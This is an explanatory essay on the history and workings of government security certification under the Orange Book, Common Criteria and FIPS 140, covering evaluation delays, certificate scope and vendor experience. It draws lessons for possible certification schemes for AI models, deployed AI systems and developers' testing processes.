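# Slow security certification under the Orange Book, Common Criteria and FIPS 140, and its lessons for AI evaluation schemes

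## What a government security certificate says

A government security certificate is an official statement that a specific version of a computer product, set up in a specified way, passed an examination, called an evaluation, against written security requirements. Since the 1980s, governments have certified commercial products such as operating systems, firewalls, routers and encryption software under three regimes: the Orange Book, Common Criteria and FIPS 140.

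The US Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in 1983, soon known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It dealt mainly with operating systems that held classified data for users with different clearances, and graded them from D, the lowest class, to A1, the highest.

Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408, took over in the late 1990s and covers almost any product with security functions, from databases to smart cards. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) traces it to the Orange Book and to ITSEC, the European counterpart. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs it in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) founded NIAP in 1997, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit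 by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). At the time of that audit, 22 countries had signed the arrangement to recognise one another's certificates. There were 31 by 2023, and Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware, firmware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. It does not cover the rest of the product. NIST and its Canadian partner set up the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) in July 1995 to check modules against FIPS 140-1. FIPS 140-2 followed in May 2001, and the CMVP began accepting submissions under the current version, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* set 21 September 2026 as the last day on which agencies could put FIPS 140-2 modules into new systems, so a vendor who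 wants to supply modules for those systems today needs a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

### Why governments buy by certificate

An agency that needs a firewall cannot practically take it apart and audit the code, so it relies on certification. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory, starts from this fact in *SoK*, a study of how evaluations fail. If each agency ran its own tests, they would all repeat the same work on the same product, and the vendor would have to open its designs to every customer. NIAP's brochure for buyers and vendors, *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), advertises a single evaluation, with no further round of tests at each agency.

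The need for evaluation grew when commercial security products became a ready substitute for equipment the NSA had developed. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets policy for US systems that handle classified or intelligence material, gave this as a reason for requiring it. CNSS's *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003) states the modest aim of giving buyers "some assurances that these products perform as advertised".

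Vendors have little reason of their own to pay for such assurances, because evaluation costs money and delays sales, and a rival who skips it reaches the market first. The committee therefore tried to create demand. Its policy of January 2000 told agencies to prefer evaluated products from January 2001, and Nextgov's *New federal security policy on the way* (2000) reported that the preference would become a requirement on 1 January 2002. The requirement took effect six months later, on 1 July 2002. An NSA deputy director named Jacobs told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the policy should encourage vendors to bring their products to the laboratories. Vendors had reason to doubt that the government would enforce it. Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's chief security officer, recalled in Route Fifty's *Uncle Sam gets tough on rule governing info assurance buys* (2002) that the government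 had asked for evaluations before and then kept granting waivers, but she said that "they really mean it now."

CNSS ruled out blanket waivers, but the head of a department could defer compliance for a particular purchase, normally for no more than a year, if the agency required the vendor to submit the product to a laboratory for evaluation. Encryption products were not eligible for deferral. In explaining why it allowed deferrals, the committee conceded that technology moved fast, that evaluations took time, and that some purchases could not comply at once.

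GAO's figures are consistent with the view that the purchase rule created the market. The US list grew from about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the rule, since the US scheme was young. In Britain, by contrast, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates on 1 October 2019. NCSC's *Common Criteria* cites limited demand from the British market and from developers. Britain still recognises certificates from abroad.

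FIPS 140 calls certification "validation." NIST regards data encrypted by an unvalidated cryptographic module as unprotected plaintext, so a federal agency that has to encrypt something must buy a validated module, however good the alternatives are.

### One router and four parties

An evaluation involves four parties: the vendor, a laboratory, the buyer and the scheme, which is the government body that approves laboratories, reviews their reports and issues certificates. Suppose a vendor has built a branch-office router that runs software version 4.2 and wants to sell it to the US Defense Department.

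The vendor begins with a Security Target, a document stating which parts of the router the evaluation covers and what security claims the vendor makes about them. In the United States, those claims must match a Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements for one category of product. The vendor then picks an accredited laboratory, a private test house licensed by the scheme, and negotiates a fee with it. GAO counted ten such laboratories in 2006. A vendor can therefore choose the laboratory that charges least or examines the product least thoroughly, which Ferreira and colleagues list among the common criticisms of Common Criteria.

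Next the vendor hands over the router with its manuals and design documents. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to write this material before testing could start. An evaluator follows the vendor's instructions to set up the router in the configuration that the certificate will name. According to Patel, the evaluator then spends most of her time trying to make the router fail. If the vendor claims that the router rejects an outdated encryption protocol, she tries to connect using that protocol and checks the network traffic to see whether the router rejects it. She also searches public sources for known vulnerabilities in the router and tries out what she finds. When a test exposes a flaw in a security feature, the vendor can fix the feature or, as GAO noted, withdraw it from the evaluation.

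The laboratory records every verdict in a confidential Evaluation Technical Report and sends it to the scheme, whose reviewers check the results in stages. Once the reviewers accept the results, the scheme issues the certificate, publishes the Security Target and a summary report, and adds the router to its list of evaluated products.

The router encrypts traffic, so its cryptographic module also goes through FIPS 140. While a laboratory tests the module, the CMVP has no detailed information about it and does not know when the report will arrive. NIST's *IUT List* (for "implementation under test") gives little more than the module's name, the vendor's name and a date. After the laboratory has submitted its report and paid NIST's fee, the module waits until a reviewer is free. NIST's *Modules In Process List* then shows whether the CMVP, the laboratory or the vendor must act next.

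The Defense Department's purchasing officer looks up the router after it has been certified. Her colleagues may have joined the working groups that write Protection Profiles, but she has no contract with the laboratory and will never see its technical report. The record she finds is short. For example, the entry for Cisco's Embedded Services Router 6300 in sec-certs, a database of public certification records, lists the vendor, the laboratory (Gossamer Security Solutions), the US scheme, a certification date of 21 May 2021 and an expiry date of 21 May 2023.

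### What the certificate covers and what it leaves out

In Patel's account, the imaginary router's certificate confirms only that an accredited laboratory examined this version, in this configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, using the standard's method, and that the scheme reviewed the laboratory's work.

A certificate covers only the exact version of the product that was certified. Common Criteria Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* gives the example of a product that is no longer covered once it goes from v1.0 to v1.0.1. Security fixes are not exempt, because guidance from Common Criteria (2004) counts a certified product "with patches applied to correct discovered bugs" as a changed product. If the router's vendor fixes a vulnerability in version 4.2 and ships the result as 4.2.1, the certificate does not cover 4.2.1 until the vendor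 extends it through a further procedure called assurance continuity.

The certified configuration is easier to lose, because the customer controls it. Vendors often describe it in a separate supplement, and Patel observes that administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists. Others set up the certified configuration but later change it, for instance by enabling an old cipher so that an ageing machine can connect. The product keeps working after such a change, and its entry on the scheme's list stays the same.

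The vendor sets the boundary of the evaluation in the Security Target, and a feature outside that boundary may not have been examined, even if it is the one customers use most. The vendor can also state that another system, such as the company's user directory, will check passwords. Password checking then becomes an assumption that nobody tests. In a draft of the standard, ISO/IEC advises purchasers to consider which properties the laboratory evaluated, and by which methods, before they decide that a product suits them.

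The laboratory also stops searching for known vulnerabilities on a particular day, so a flaw published the next day does not affect the verdict. *Certificate Validity* (2021), by the standard's technical committee, the Common Criteria Development Board, cites attackers' growing know-how as a reason why a certified product may become unsuitable for use. Since June 2019, certificates have stayed on the international list for five years. Member countries may set stricter terms, and the Cisco router's US certificate ran for two years.

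FIPS 140 certificates have similar limits. Each entry names a version and, where applicable, the operating environment in which the laboratory tested the module. A product that contains a validated module is not itself validated, and NIST gives no assurance that it uses the module correctly. "Validated" means that a laboratory tested the module and the CMVP confirmed the result, but a vendor may call a product "FIPS 140-3 compliant" based only on its own belief, without any test.

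None of this establishes that a product is secure, or that its vendor may sell it to the government. GAO reports a CNSS statement that a listed product has met the claims made for it but is not necessarily secure. In November 2018, after Congress had barred federal agencies from dealing with certain named companies, NIST told vendors in its *Archived Notices* that the CMVP would still validate modules from any company, but that validation alone did not entitle anyone to sell to the government.

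### Two charges against slow certification

Critics say that approval took so long that products were out of date by the time it came, and that the cost of re-approval discouraged vendors from shipping patches. Both claims are plausible because a certificate covers one version on one date, but that doesn't prove them true.

Government sources establish that certification was delayed and that customers noticed. Of the 18 agencies in GAO's survey that had bought NIAP-evaluated products, ten complained that the listed products were not the most current versions. In September 2020 NIST stated on the CMVP's web page that the program was "experiencing a significant backlog". These sources do not establish how old the listed versions were, or how much of the wait was due to the scheme and how much to the vendor. GAO also found that vendors measured the wait from the day they decided to seek a certificate,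 while laboratories measured it from the day they signed a contract.

The charge about patches combines two claims that need separate evidence, that vendors withhold patches and that customers don't install patches that vendors release promptly. Patel describes the customer's choice. An operator can apply the patch and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. He reports that both happen in the field but doesn't say how common either is. Withholding a patch does wider damage because every customer goes without it, including those who never cared about the certificate.

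### What an AI certificate could certify

Anyone who proposes to "certify AI evaluations" has to specify what the certificate would apply to. There are three candidates, each with a rough counterpart in the regimes above.

An AI certificate could cover a model, meaning a particular set of trained weights, tested on its own. FIPS 140 certificates similarly cover cryptographic modules, which other companies build into their products. In both cases the certificate can still apply to the certified part inside a product, but the tester of that part cannot vouch for what another company builds around it. Further training would produce a new version of the model, which might need re-approval.

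A scheme could instead certify the deployed system, meaning the model, its safeguards (the developer's filters, monitors and access rules) and any tools it can use. This is most like certifying the router in its evaluated configuration, and it is closer to what people use. It is also the hardest to keep unchanged, because even adjusting a filter changes the configuration, and under the Common Criteria rule the certificate would then no longer apply.

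The remaining option is to certify the developer's testing process, which covers who runs the tests, how they choose them, and what they do with a bad result. This would resemble the accreditation of laboratories. According to GAO, US accreditors review each laboratory every year for competence and compliance with standards, but accreditation does not guarantee the laboratory's performance or its test data. A process certificate would stay valid when the developer changes its model, which would remove most of the pressure for re-approval. But a buyer would learn only that the developer tests its models competently, and would still have to ask how the model on offer did in the tests.

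## Writing and interpreting the Orange Book criteria

In the 1960s the US military began using computers that many people could work on at once. Those people held different clearances, and no operating system of the time could reliably keep a Secret-cleared programmer out of a Top Secret file. A panel advising the Air Force estimated in 1972 that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year. At first the government paid contractors to build such computers. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, changed the plan so that the government would publish criteria, computer makers would build commercial products to meet them, and a government center would grade the products. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* says the manufacturers found this less objectionable than building to government specifications.

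The Defense Department set up the center inside the NSA in 1981. It became the National Computer Security Center in 1985. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is a different body.

### Seven classes built around military secrecy

On most computers the owner of a file decides who may read it. This is called discretionary access control, and it gives no protection against a Trojan horse, a program that does something else in addition to its advertised job. If an officer with a Top Secret clearance runs one, the program can read any file she can read and copy the contents into a file that colleagues with lower clearances can open.

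Mandatory access control takes that choice away from users and their programs. The system gives every file a classification label and every user a clearance, and enforces two rules. A user cannot read a file above her clearance, and a program working with Top Secret material cannot write to a file with a lower label. The second rule stops the Trojan horse. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organization MITRE, turned these rules into a mathematical model in 1973.

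The lower Orange Book classes build up to this model, and the higher ones require increasing evidence that the system enforces it. Each class includes all the requirements of the class below. The examples in the table come from the first public draft of the criteria and a speech by Roger Schell, the Center's deputy director, both from May 1982. The counts come from Lipner's history and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

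| Class | What it added | Example named in 1982 | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the class for products that fail the others | None | – |
| C1 | Users can keep other people out of their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability, a log of security events, no leftover data in reused storage | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory access control | GCOS, a Honeywell mainframe system with added controls | 28 |
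| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, applied to everything in the system | Multics, a time-sharing system, as modified for the Pentagon | 6 |
| B3 | A security core that checks every access and is small enough to analyse and test | An unfinished redesign of Multics | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design fits the policy model | Honeywell's SCOMP and three others | 4 |

From B2 upward, vendors also had to deal with covert channels, which are ways of leaking information without opening a forbidden file. For example, a program with access to Top Secret data might occupy the processor until a chosen moment, and a program with lower clearance could then use the system clock to learn when that moment was. Such leaks are slow, but developers in the 1970s found that they could not close every channel without badly slowing the machine for legitimate users.

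Class A1 required proof of the design only. Early drafts had a further class, A2, in which the vendor would also have had to prove that the finished code matched the design, but the drafters dropped it because nobody could yet do this for a real product. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that Boyer and Moore, two specialists in automated proof, called proving the design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, of the research institute SRI, defended it. He thought the quickest gains came from finding flaws in the design, since proofs about the code were worthless if the specification was wrong.

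The Orange Book's writers also argued over whether to have fixed classes at all. Schaefer, the Center's former chief scientist, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that a MITRE report proposed letting each developer choose requirements from a menu to suit the product's intended use. Supporters said that a machine on which users could only run set transactions did not need every protection that a freely programmable one did. Schell, who won the argument, replied that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but cannot be expected to compare competing technical ideas, so they needed a short ranked list. As a result, a simple product, however reliably built, could not earn a high class without all the functions that class required. European governments, especially the British, objected to this, which is one reason Common Criteria separates what a product does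 from how deeply the laboratory examines it.

The Center's staff nicknamed B1 "training wheels". They expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the more secure systems the staff really wanted.

### From proposal to listing

The Center charged no fee for an evaluation. Its evaluators worked for the NSA or for a few research organizations under federal contract, so a vendor could not shop around for a lenient laboratory. The vendor still paid for preparation, travel, and the time its engineers spent answering questions. *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998), by the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, the NSA unit that did this work for the Center, describes the evaluation steps as they stood near the end of the regime.

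The vendor first submitted a proposal describing the product and its likely market in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The evaluators could reject a product that lacked such a market, because the law barred them from evaluating products not meant to protect classified information. In a technical assessment, the vendor then had to show that the design and supporting documents were complete. If they weren't, evaluators or outside contractors advised the vendor on what to fix.

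About five evaluators then spent seven to ten days on an Intensive Preliminary Technical Review, usually at the vendor's site. They read the manuals and test plans, listened to presentations, and reported on whether the product was ready. The evaluation itself began only once the product had passed this review and evaluators were available. The vendor first taught the team how the product worked. The team analysed the hardware, software and documents, ran the vendor's tests, and added tests of its own. Once senior evaluators approved the results, the product went on the Evaluated Products List. Under the Rating Maintenance Phase, a vendor could later extend the rating to new versions.

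The Trusted Product Evaluation Program expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about one year from the preliminary review to the final technical review, and the higher classes to take longer. It advised C2 and B1 vendors to schedule the preliminary review about eight months before release. Even if everything went to plan, the rating would therefore arrive about four months after release.

That year also leaves out the vendor's preparation and any wait for evaluators. Earlier evaluations had included the time vendors spent repairing their documents and tests, which the preliminary review was meant to limit. Some of the apparent gain in speed may therefore have come from measuring from a later starting point.

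Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, shows how long it could take to reach the highest class, A1. Its developers started work in 1984, and it received its rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Neumann told MacKenzie and Pottinger that by the time a system passed, its vendor had moved on by three or four versions. Schaefer writes that evaluated products were several maintenance releases behind the ones on sale, and that vendors sometimes cancelled projects because the hardware had become obsolete during evaluation. Neither gives a count, but Schaefer's admission is hard to dismiss because he had good reason to defend the Center.

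### How the requirements grew

The authors wrote the criteria quickly. They published a first draft in May 1982 and hoped to finish by October, but comments filled file drawers and the final version took until August 1983. Schell had suggested naming real systems as examples for each class to keep the authors focused. A later draft dropped the examples, which Schaefer says "got forgotten along the way". Lipner thinks the loss mattered because evaluators then had to interpret each requirement without a real system to compare it with.

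Keeping the examples would also have caused problems, because several did not fit the final wording. KVM/370, one of the candidates for A1, isolated groups of users in separate virtual machines. It could not identify which person inside a shared virtual machine was opening a file, and the criteria required control over individuals from C1 upward. Schaefer concludes that it would have received a D. If the drafters had tested their wording on their own examples before publishing, they would have found the problem in time to fix it.

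A dispute over the phrase "named objects" affected many more products. At C2 a system had to control access to "named objects (e.g. files and programs)", and vendors adapting existing operating systems needed to know what else counted. If the channels that programs use to exchange messages were named objects, for example, the vendor had to add access controls and logging to each one. Evaluators and vendors also argued over whether any objects could be exempt, and over how far login and logging rules applied to operators who already had physical access to the machine.

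Documentation also caused friction. For C2 and B1, the criteria required little design documentation: a statement of the product's "philosophy of protection", descriptions of the interfaces between its modules and, at B1, an informal model of its security policy. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much more, reasonably arguing that they could not judge a system they did not understand. But commercial vendors often had patchy or outdated design documents, so they hired people to write new ones. Lipner reports that these served to satisfy the evaluators and did not guide the engineers who built the products.

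In 1985 the Center's evaluators opened an online forum where they and the vendors could discuss what the criteria meant. By 2000 it held more than 2,500 entries. One, from March 1988, defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Most entries were technical. Lipner finds an adversarial tone in some exchanges from the mid- and late 1980s, but warns against reading the forum as a simple fight between two sides.

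Vendors with unusual designs had the most trouble. One vendor had a computer that only administered the system, with no ordinary users or untrusted software that could attack its security software. The evaluators still required the vendor to isolate that security software from the rest of the machine. A former employee of the vendor told Lipner that the evaluators "made up" an interpretation when a product didn't match their idea of how it should work. This is one side's recollection, but it fits the forum's definition of "security relevant" fairly well.

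The Center's managers decided not to change the text after August 1983, because they were trying to get the rest of the Defense Department to adopt the criteria as an official standard and did not want to reopen settled wording. The department adopted them in December 1985. In the meantime, Schaefer writes, the staff had to defend criteria they knew were flawed. Asking the authors what they had meant did not help, because they often disagreed.

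Evaluators treated their decisions as precedents. Each interpretation of the criteria went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision, which took from weeks to years. A vendor might need an interpretation to choose between two designs, but the evaluation team could not give reliable advice until the process ended. Schaefer says that interpretations always seemed to add requirements rather than clarify existing ones, and that they applied to evaluations already under way. The Center's staff called this "criteria creep".

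Vendors could comment on proposed interpretations, according to the Trusted Product Evaluation Program, but Lipner reports that they found the process opaque and one-sided. Both accounts can be true, since a group of evaluators drafted the interpretations and the program made the final decision. Vendors also complained that many evaluators were recent graduates with less experience than the engineers whose work they were judging. Schaefer accepts that experienced evaluators were scarce, because many people who could build secure systems preferred that to checking other people's.

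He also regrets some omissions that would have been easy to avoid. Nobody asked experienced procurement officers to review the wording, no contract lawyers took part, and the glossary was an afterthought. He considers the poor glossary a significant cause of the long interpretation process.

### IBM's RACF

RACF added access controls to IBM's primary mainframe operating system, and the 1982 draft named it as an example of C2. Yet when the Center completed its first evaluations in 1984, it gave RACF a C1 rating. ACF2, a competing product, received C2 at about the same time.

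The two insiders, Lipner and Schaefer, remember different reasons for RACF's rating. Lipner found no document explaining it, but recalls that people at the time talked about reused storage. RACF did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones, and IBM's engineers thought adding the guarantee would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, says the problem was the security log, which customers could switch off to gain speed.

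On either account, IBM had put performance ahead of a requirement already in the published text, so RACF is poor evidence of criteria creep. It does show how little a vendor could rely on its product being named in a draft. Schaefer admits that he and the Center's director were more embarrassed than IBM's representative. No other product received a C1 rating, and the evaluation program later stopped accepting most products aimed at that class, which it considered unsuitable for classified data.

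### "C2 by '92"

The Center completed only 16 evaluations from 1984 to 1989, few of them in the higher classes. It responded by aiming for a lower class, C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the Center promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92".

Vendors did have their products evaluated, though mostly after the date in the slogan. Lipner's table lists six completed evaluations in 1992, 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. The total for 1984 to 1998 is 76, of which 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and 15 at B2 or above. Lipner judges that the policy worked, but cautions that repeat evaluations inflate the figures. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so a government customer could hardly buy a commercial system without the rating.

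Customers did not necessarily run a rated product in the configuration that the evaluators had tested. In the summer of 1996, for example, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and disabled floppy drives, as MacKenzie and Pottinger note.

Products did not move up from C2 to the higher classes as planned. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, counted government security evaluations from 1984 to 2006, under the Orange Book and its successors, and found that very few products changed their level. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. Later evaluations in those classes covered further versions of SCOMP and of Secure Xenix. IBM had built Secure Xenix, then gave it to Walker's consulting company rather than continue selling it.

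### Why the higher classes failed

Digital Equipment came close to offering another. It conceived a secure operating system for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but began full testing with outside customers only in late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones, the software did not support Ethernet, and many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations. The developers believed the system could earn an A1 rating. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it in 1990 because he did not expect enough sales to pay for further work. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems also threatened sales to allied countries.

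Digital cancelled the product before it had completed an evaluation, so the wait for a certificate cannot explain this case. Building the product had taken most of the decade. Smith reports that the secure base of LOCK, another system aimed at A1, took 211,000 hours of labor, or roughly a hundred person-years. A customer who needed a current product would have had to wait whether development or evaluation was slow, but a faster evaluation service would not have shortened development.

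Customers also disliked what the higher classes required. Schaefer had seen the problem in the late 1960s on ADEPT-50, an early secure system used at the Pentagon. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and limited access to people who could open all of those files. Users kept creating files that nobody else could read. Later, the Naval Research Laboratory tried the Bell–LaPadula rules on military email and found the result almost unusable. Designers could exempt trusted programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the mathematical argument for the system's security.

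Commercial buyers had even less use for the labels. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to data than about keeping it secret, and they had no hierarchy of clearances to enforce. By 1990 it was clear that they did not want mandatory access control, although the Center had expected them to.

That left the government as the remaining customer, and it bought little. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP. When the company considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so Honeywell decided against further formal proofs. One developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would ask for strong security in their requests for proposals and then weaken or waive the requirement.

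Some agencies made the opposite mistake and demanded A1 systems for jobs where B1 would have been enough. Even an agency that chose a sensible level could have trouble buying a system that met it. When the Air Force tried to specify a B2 system, a procurement officer refused because Multics was the only evaluated B2 system, so the requirement would have ruled out competition.

The NSA sometimes accepted systems without a certificate. Smith worked on a mail guard, built on LOCK, that passed email between classified and less classified networks. The guard never completed its A1 evaluation, partly because the NSA had not arranged to pay for it. The agency adopted the guard anyway because it found the developers' own evidence persuasive. Schaefer found it impossible to get the Center's director and most of its office chiefs to use the commercial products on their own list.

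MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Demanding requirements and slow evaluation made products expensive and outdated, so customers bought something else, and the small market then pushed the cost of each copy higher. This circle makes the causes hard to separate at A1. C2 vendors dealt with the same Center and argued over the same interpretations, but they still sought ratings because a purchasing policy supported C2 and it did not require labels that customers would not use. So slow evaluation alone was not enough to keep vendors away. The comparison is only partial, because a C2 evaluation was also shorter and cheaper to prepare for.

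The 28 evaluations at B1 are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that customers rejected mandatory access control. Some of them were repeats. The Defense Intelligence Agency's own criteria for workstations that handled several categories of intelligence at once also required assurance equivalent to B1, which gave vendors a definite buyer who needed the labels.

### Two verdicts from insiders

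Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good. In his view it led researchers and vendors into "blind alleys", among them mandatory access control, formal models of it, and excessive documentation. He adds that the government was never a big enough customer to change how companies built their products. Lipner worked on the Air Force research behind the criteria, reviewed them before publication, managed Digital's cancelled A1 project, and later ran a security program at Microsoft. Because he gave up on an A1 product himself, he has some reason to blame the market, but Honeywell's poor sales support his explanation.

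Schaefer puts more of the blame on how the Center applied the criteria. He says that evaluation and interpretation were slow and overcautious, and that this drove vendors away, largely because they could not predict what a rating would cost or how long it would take. He still defends the seven fixed classes, and thinks the Common Criteria's menus of requirements leave buyers with too many slightly different sets to compare. He also regards the systems that replaced Multics and similar systems as far less secure. His complaint about unpredictability is convincing, given how long interpretations took, but a faster process would still have offered banks labels they didn't want.

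The best evidence for the Orange Book's success is its C2 rating. Most major vendors sought the rating for their operating systems, and the features it required, such as individual logins and security logs, are now common. Lipner grants that this is the stronger claim to success, but calls it an open question whether vendors would have added the features anyway. The later US scheme departed from the Center's approach in 2014, when it decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

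## Taking a product through Common Criteria

Common Criteria differs from the Orange Book in two ways that affect how long an evaluation takes. First, the vendor writes its own list of security claims, so the vendor, laboratory and scheme must first agree on what to examine. Second, private laboratories charge the vendor for work that government evaluators did for free. The vendor no longer waits for a government team before testing starts, but it pays for every round of corrections.

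Patel sorts the failures that stall evaluations into classes numbered E1 to E9, roughly in the order an evaluator meets them. E9 covers what happens after certification, when vendors ship patches and customers change settings. His first-hand knowledge comes from one US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, mainly from testing the cryptographic functions of network and server products, and he makes no claim about how often any failure occurs. One of his conditions for listing a failure was that the product team could have prevented it, which partly explains his conclusion that vendors could avoid most of them.

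### Drawing the boundary

The vendor of the branch-office router starts with the Security Target and has to decide which parts of the router to put inside the evaluation boundary. If it includes a software library licensed from another company, the laboratory will want design documents for the library and a way to test it. The vendor may have neither, which would delay the evaluation. A narrower boundary avoids the delay, but the certificate may then not cover features that customers rely on.

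Patel's class E1 covers boundaries drawn in the wrong place, which he blames on how companies choose them. Marketing staff want to certify as much as possible, a hired consultant wants the smallest claim that will pass, and either may decide before anyone has checked which components the vendor can document. If the boundary moves later, the test plans have to change too. Patel found signs of such changes in published Security Targets. A 2015 Security Target from the Canadian scheme records that the vendor expanded the boundary in response to the certifier. Another, for Red Hat's JBoss software, shows requirements dropped in one revision and components added in a later one.

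Vendors also disliked having to write the Security Target early. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at Symantec, complained in Route Fifty's *Under attack* that the information it required often did not exist until late in development. He wanted a more abstract document that vendors could write sooner, so that evaluation could keep pace with development. Audrey Dale, NIAP's director, rejected the idea: "We don't want to evaluate a product in development." A vendor with a finished product then had to hold it back or sell it uncertified during evaluation. However, GAO met one vendor that had entered evaluation before public release, so a head start was possible.

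### Choosing a level or a profile

At the time of GAO's 2006 audit, a vendor in the US scheme chose an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. Claiming a Protection Profile was optional. The table shows GAO's summary of the levels alongside Route Fifty's count of 186 certified products from about the same period.

| Level | What the evaluation involves | Products |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent testing against a specification, and a check of the manuals | 5 |
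| EAL2 | Examination of the product's structure, for low to moderate assurance | 90 |
| EAL3 | Spot checks of the vendor's test results, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities | 33 |
| EAL4 | Examination of the design, and an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities | 53 |
| EAL5 | A semiformal design, and a search that must show resistance to moderately capable attackers | 3 |
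| EAL6 | A semiformal, verified design, and resistance to highly capable attackers | 0 |
| EAL7 | A formal design, and independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results | 2 |

About 95 percent of these products were at EAL2 to EAL4. Vendors had little reason to go higher, because other countries recognised certificates only up to EAL4, and above that level the NSA had to do part of the testing.

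A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, and NIAP warned buyers not to judge a product's security by the level alone. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, overstated the problem when he told Route Fifty that the laboratories were testing paperwork and not products, since even EAL1 includes independent tests. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that even the high levels required only that the code correspond to its specification. Nobody had to search the code for bugs, so a buyer could trust the specification but not the program.

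NIAP has since dropped the levels. Under its present rule, exact conformance, every product in a category must meet the same Protection Profile, with no requirements added or omitted. Vendors often pick a profile because customers demand it, then discover that their product cannot meet it. Patel calls this problem class E2. For example, if the profile requires a router to store its security log locally and the router has no storage for one, rewording the Security Target will not help. The vendor has to release new firmware, renegotiate its claims or give up. Patel estimates that one engineer could find such gaps in about a week by checking the profile line by line before the vendor signs a contract.

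Fixed profiles have reduced the room for argument, but they still need interpreting, as the Orange Book did, and sometimes the scheme has to issue a ruling. In 2021 NIAP settled a case over missing log storage this way, and an earlier ruling dealt with conflicting requirements in a profile for wireless equipment.

### Documents and manuals

The laboratories estimated that vendors spent six months on the documents that evaluators need. The functional specification has to describe each security interface precisely enough for the evaluator to compare it with the Security Target. Version records have to prove that the firmware she is testing is the firmware that the certificate will name. Patel reports that vendors often assemble the specification from datasheets, which describe the product's purpose but little of how its interfaces behave. The laboratory sends such documents back, sometimes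 several times. He classes this problem as E4, weak evidence, and says that it slows an evaluation but seldom makes it fail.

Faults in the installation guide have their own class, E8. The evaluator starts by following the guide to put the router in the configuration that the certificate will describe. Steps may be missing, the guide may refer to a menu that the vendor renamed two firmware versions ago, or a setting may vanish when the router restarts. After enough failed steps, she has to reset the router to its factory settings and begin again, even though she has the Security Target and the test plan to consult. Patel traces these faults to writers who work from specifications and never try the procedure on a new device. A laboratory that had evaluated 90 products told GAO that it had found errors in the documentation of every one.

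This kind of delay benefits customers, who get a guide that works. It should also shrink with practice. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors who kept their documents up to date finished later evaluations faster and more cheaply.

### Laboratory tests

Once the router is in the right configuration, the evaluator runs the tests that the profile prescribes. The Security Target may list twelve cipher suites, combinations of encryption methods that two machines can agree to use. She tries them one at a time and finds that the router supports nine. Patel's class E3 covers mismatches like this between the claims and the product. They are usually honest mistakes. The vendor may have copied the Security Target from an earlier model, or its installation guide may switch off a feature that the Security Target claims.

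Such a mistake is expensive because it is discovered so late. The laboratory stops testing the requirement, the vendor amends the Security Target, and the scheme has to review the new text. The tests are public, so the vendor could have run them first. According to Patel, many first-time vendors don't know this.

The evaluator also has to record each result well enough to convince a sceptical reviewer, usually with a capture of the network traffic and screenshots tied to one build. If the vendor changes the build halfway through, weeks of recordings can become useless, so a vendor that finds a bug during evaluation has a reason to leave it unfixed until the certificate arrives. Refusals are especially hard to record. When the router rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the capture shows an encrypted exchange and a closed connection, but not why the router rejected the password.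 Patel advises vendors to make their products log the reason for each refusal.

#### Cryptography

The longest waits in Patel's account come from cryptography, his class E5. NIAP requires a NIST certificate for every algorithm the vendor claims, if NIST has a program to test it. The vendor's certificate may be for a different processor or for a version of the library that predates the latest patch. The laboratory cannot substitute its own tests, so the evaluation stops.

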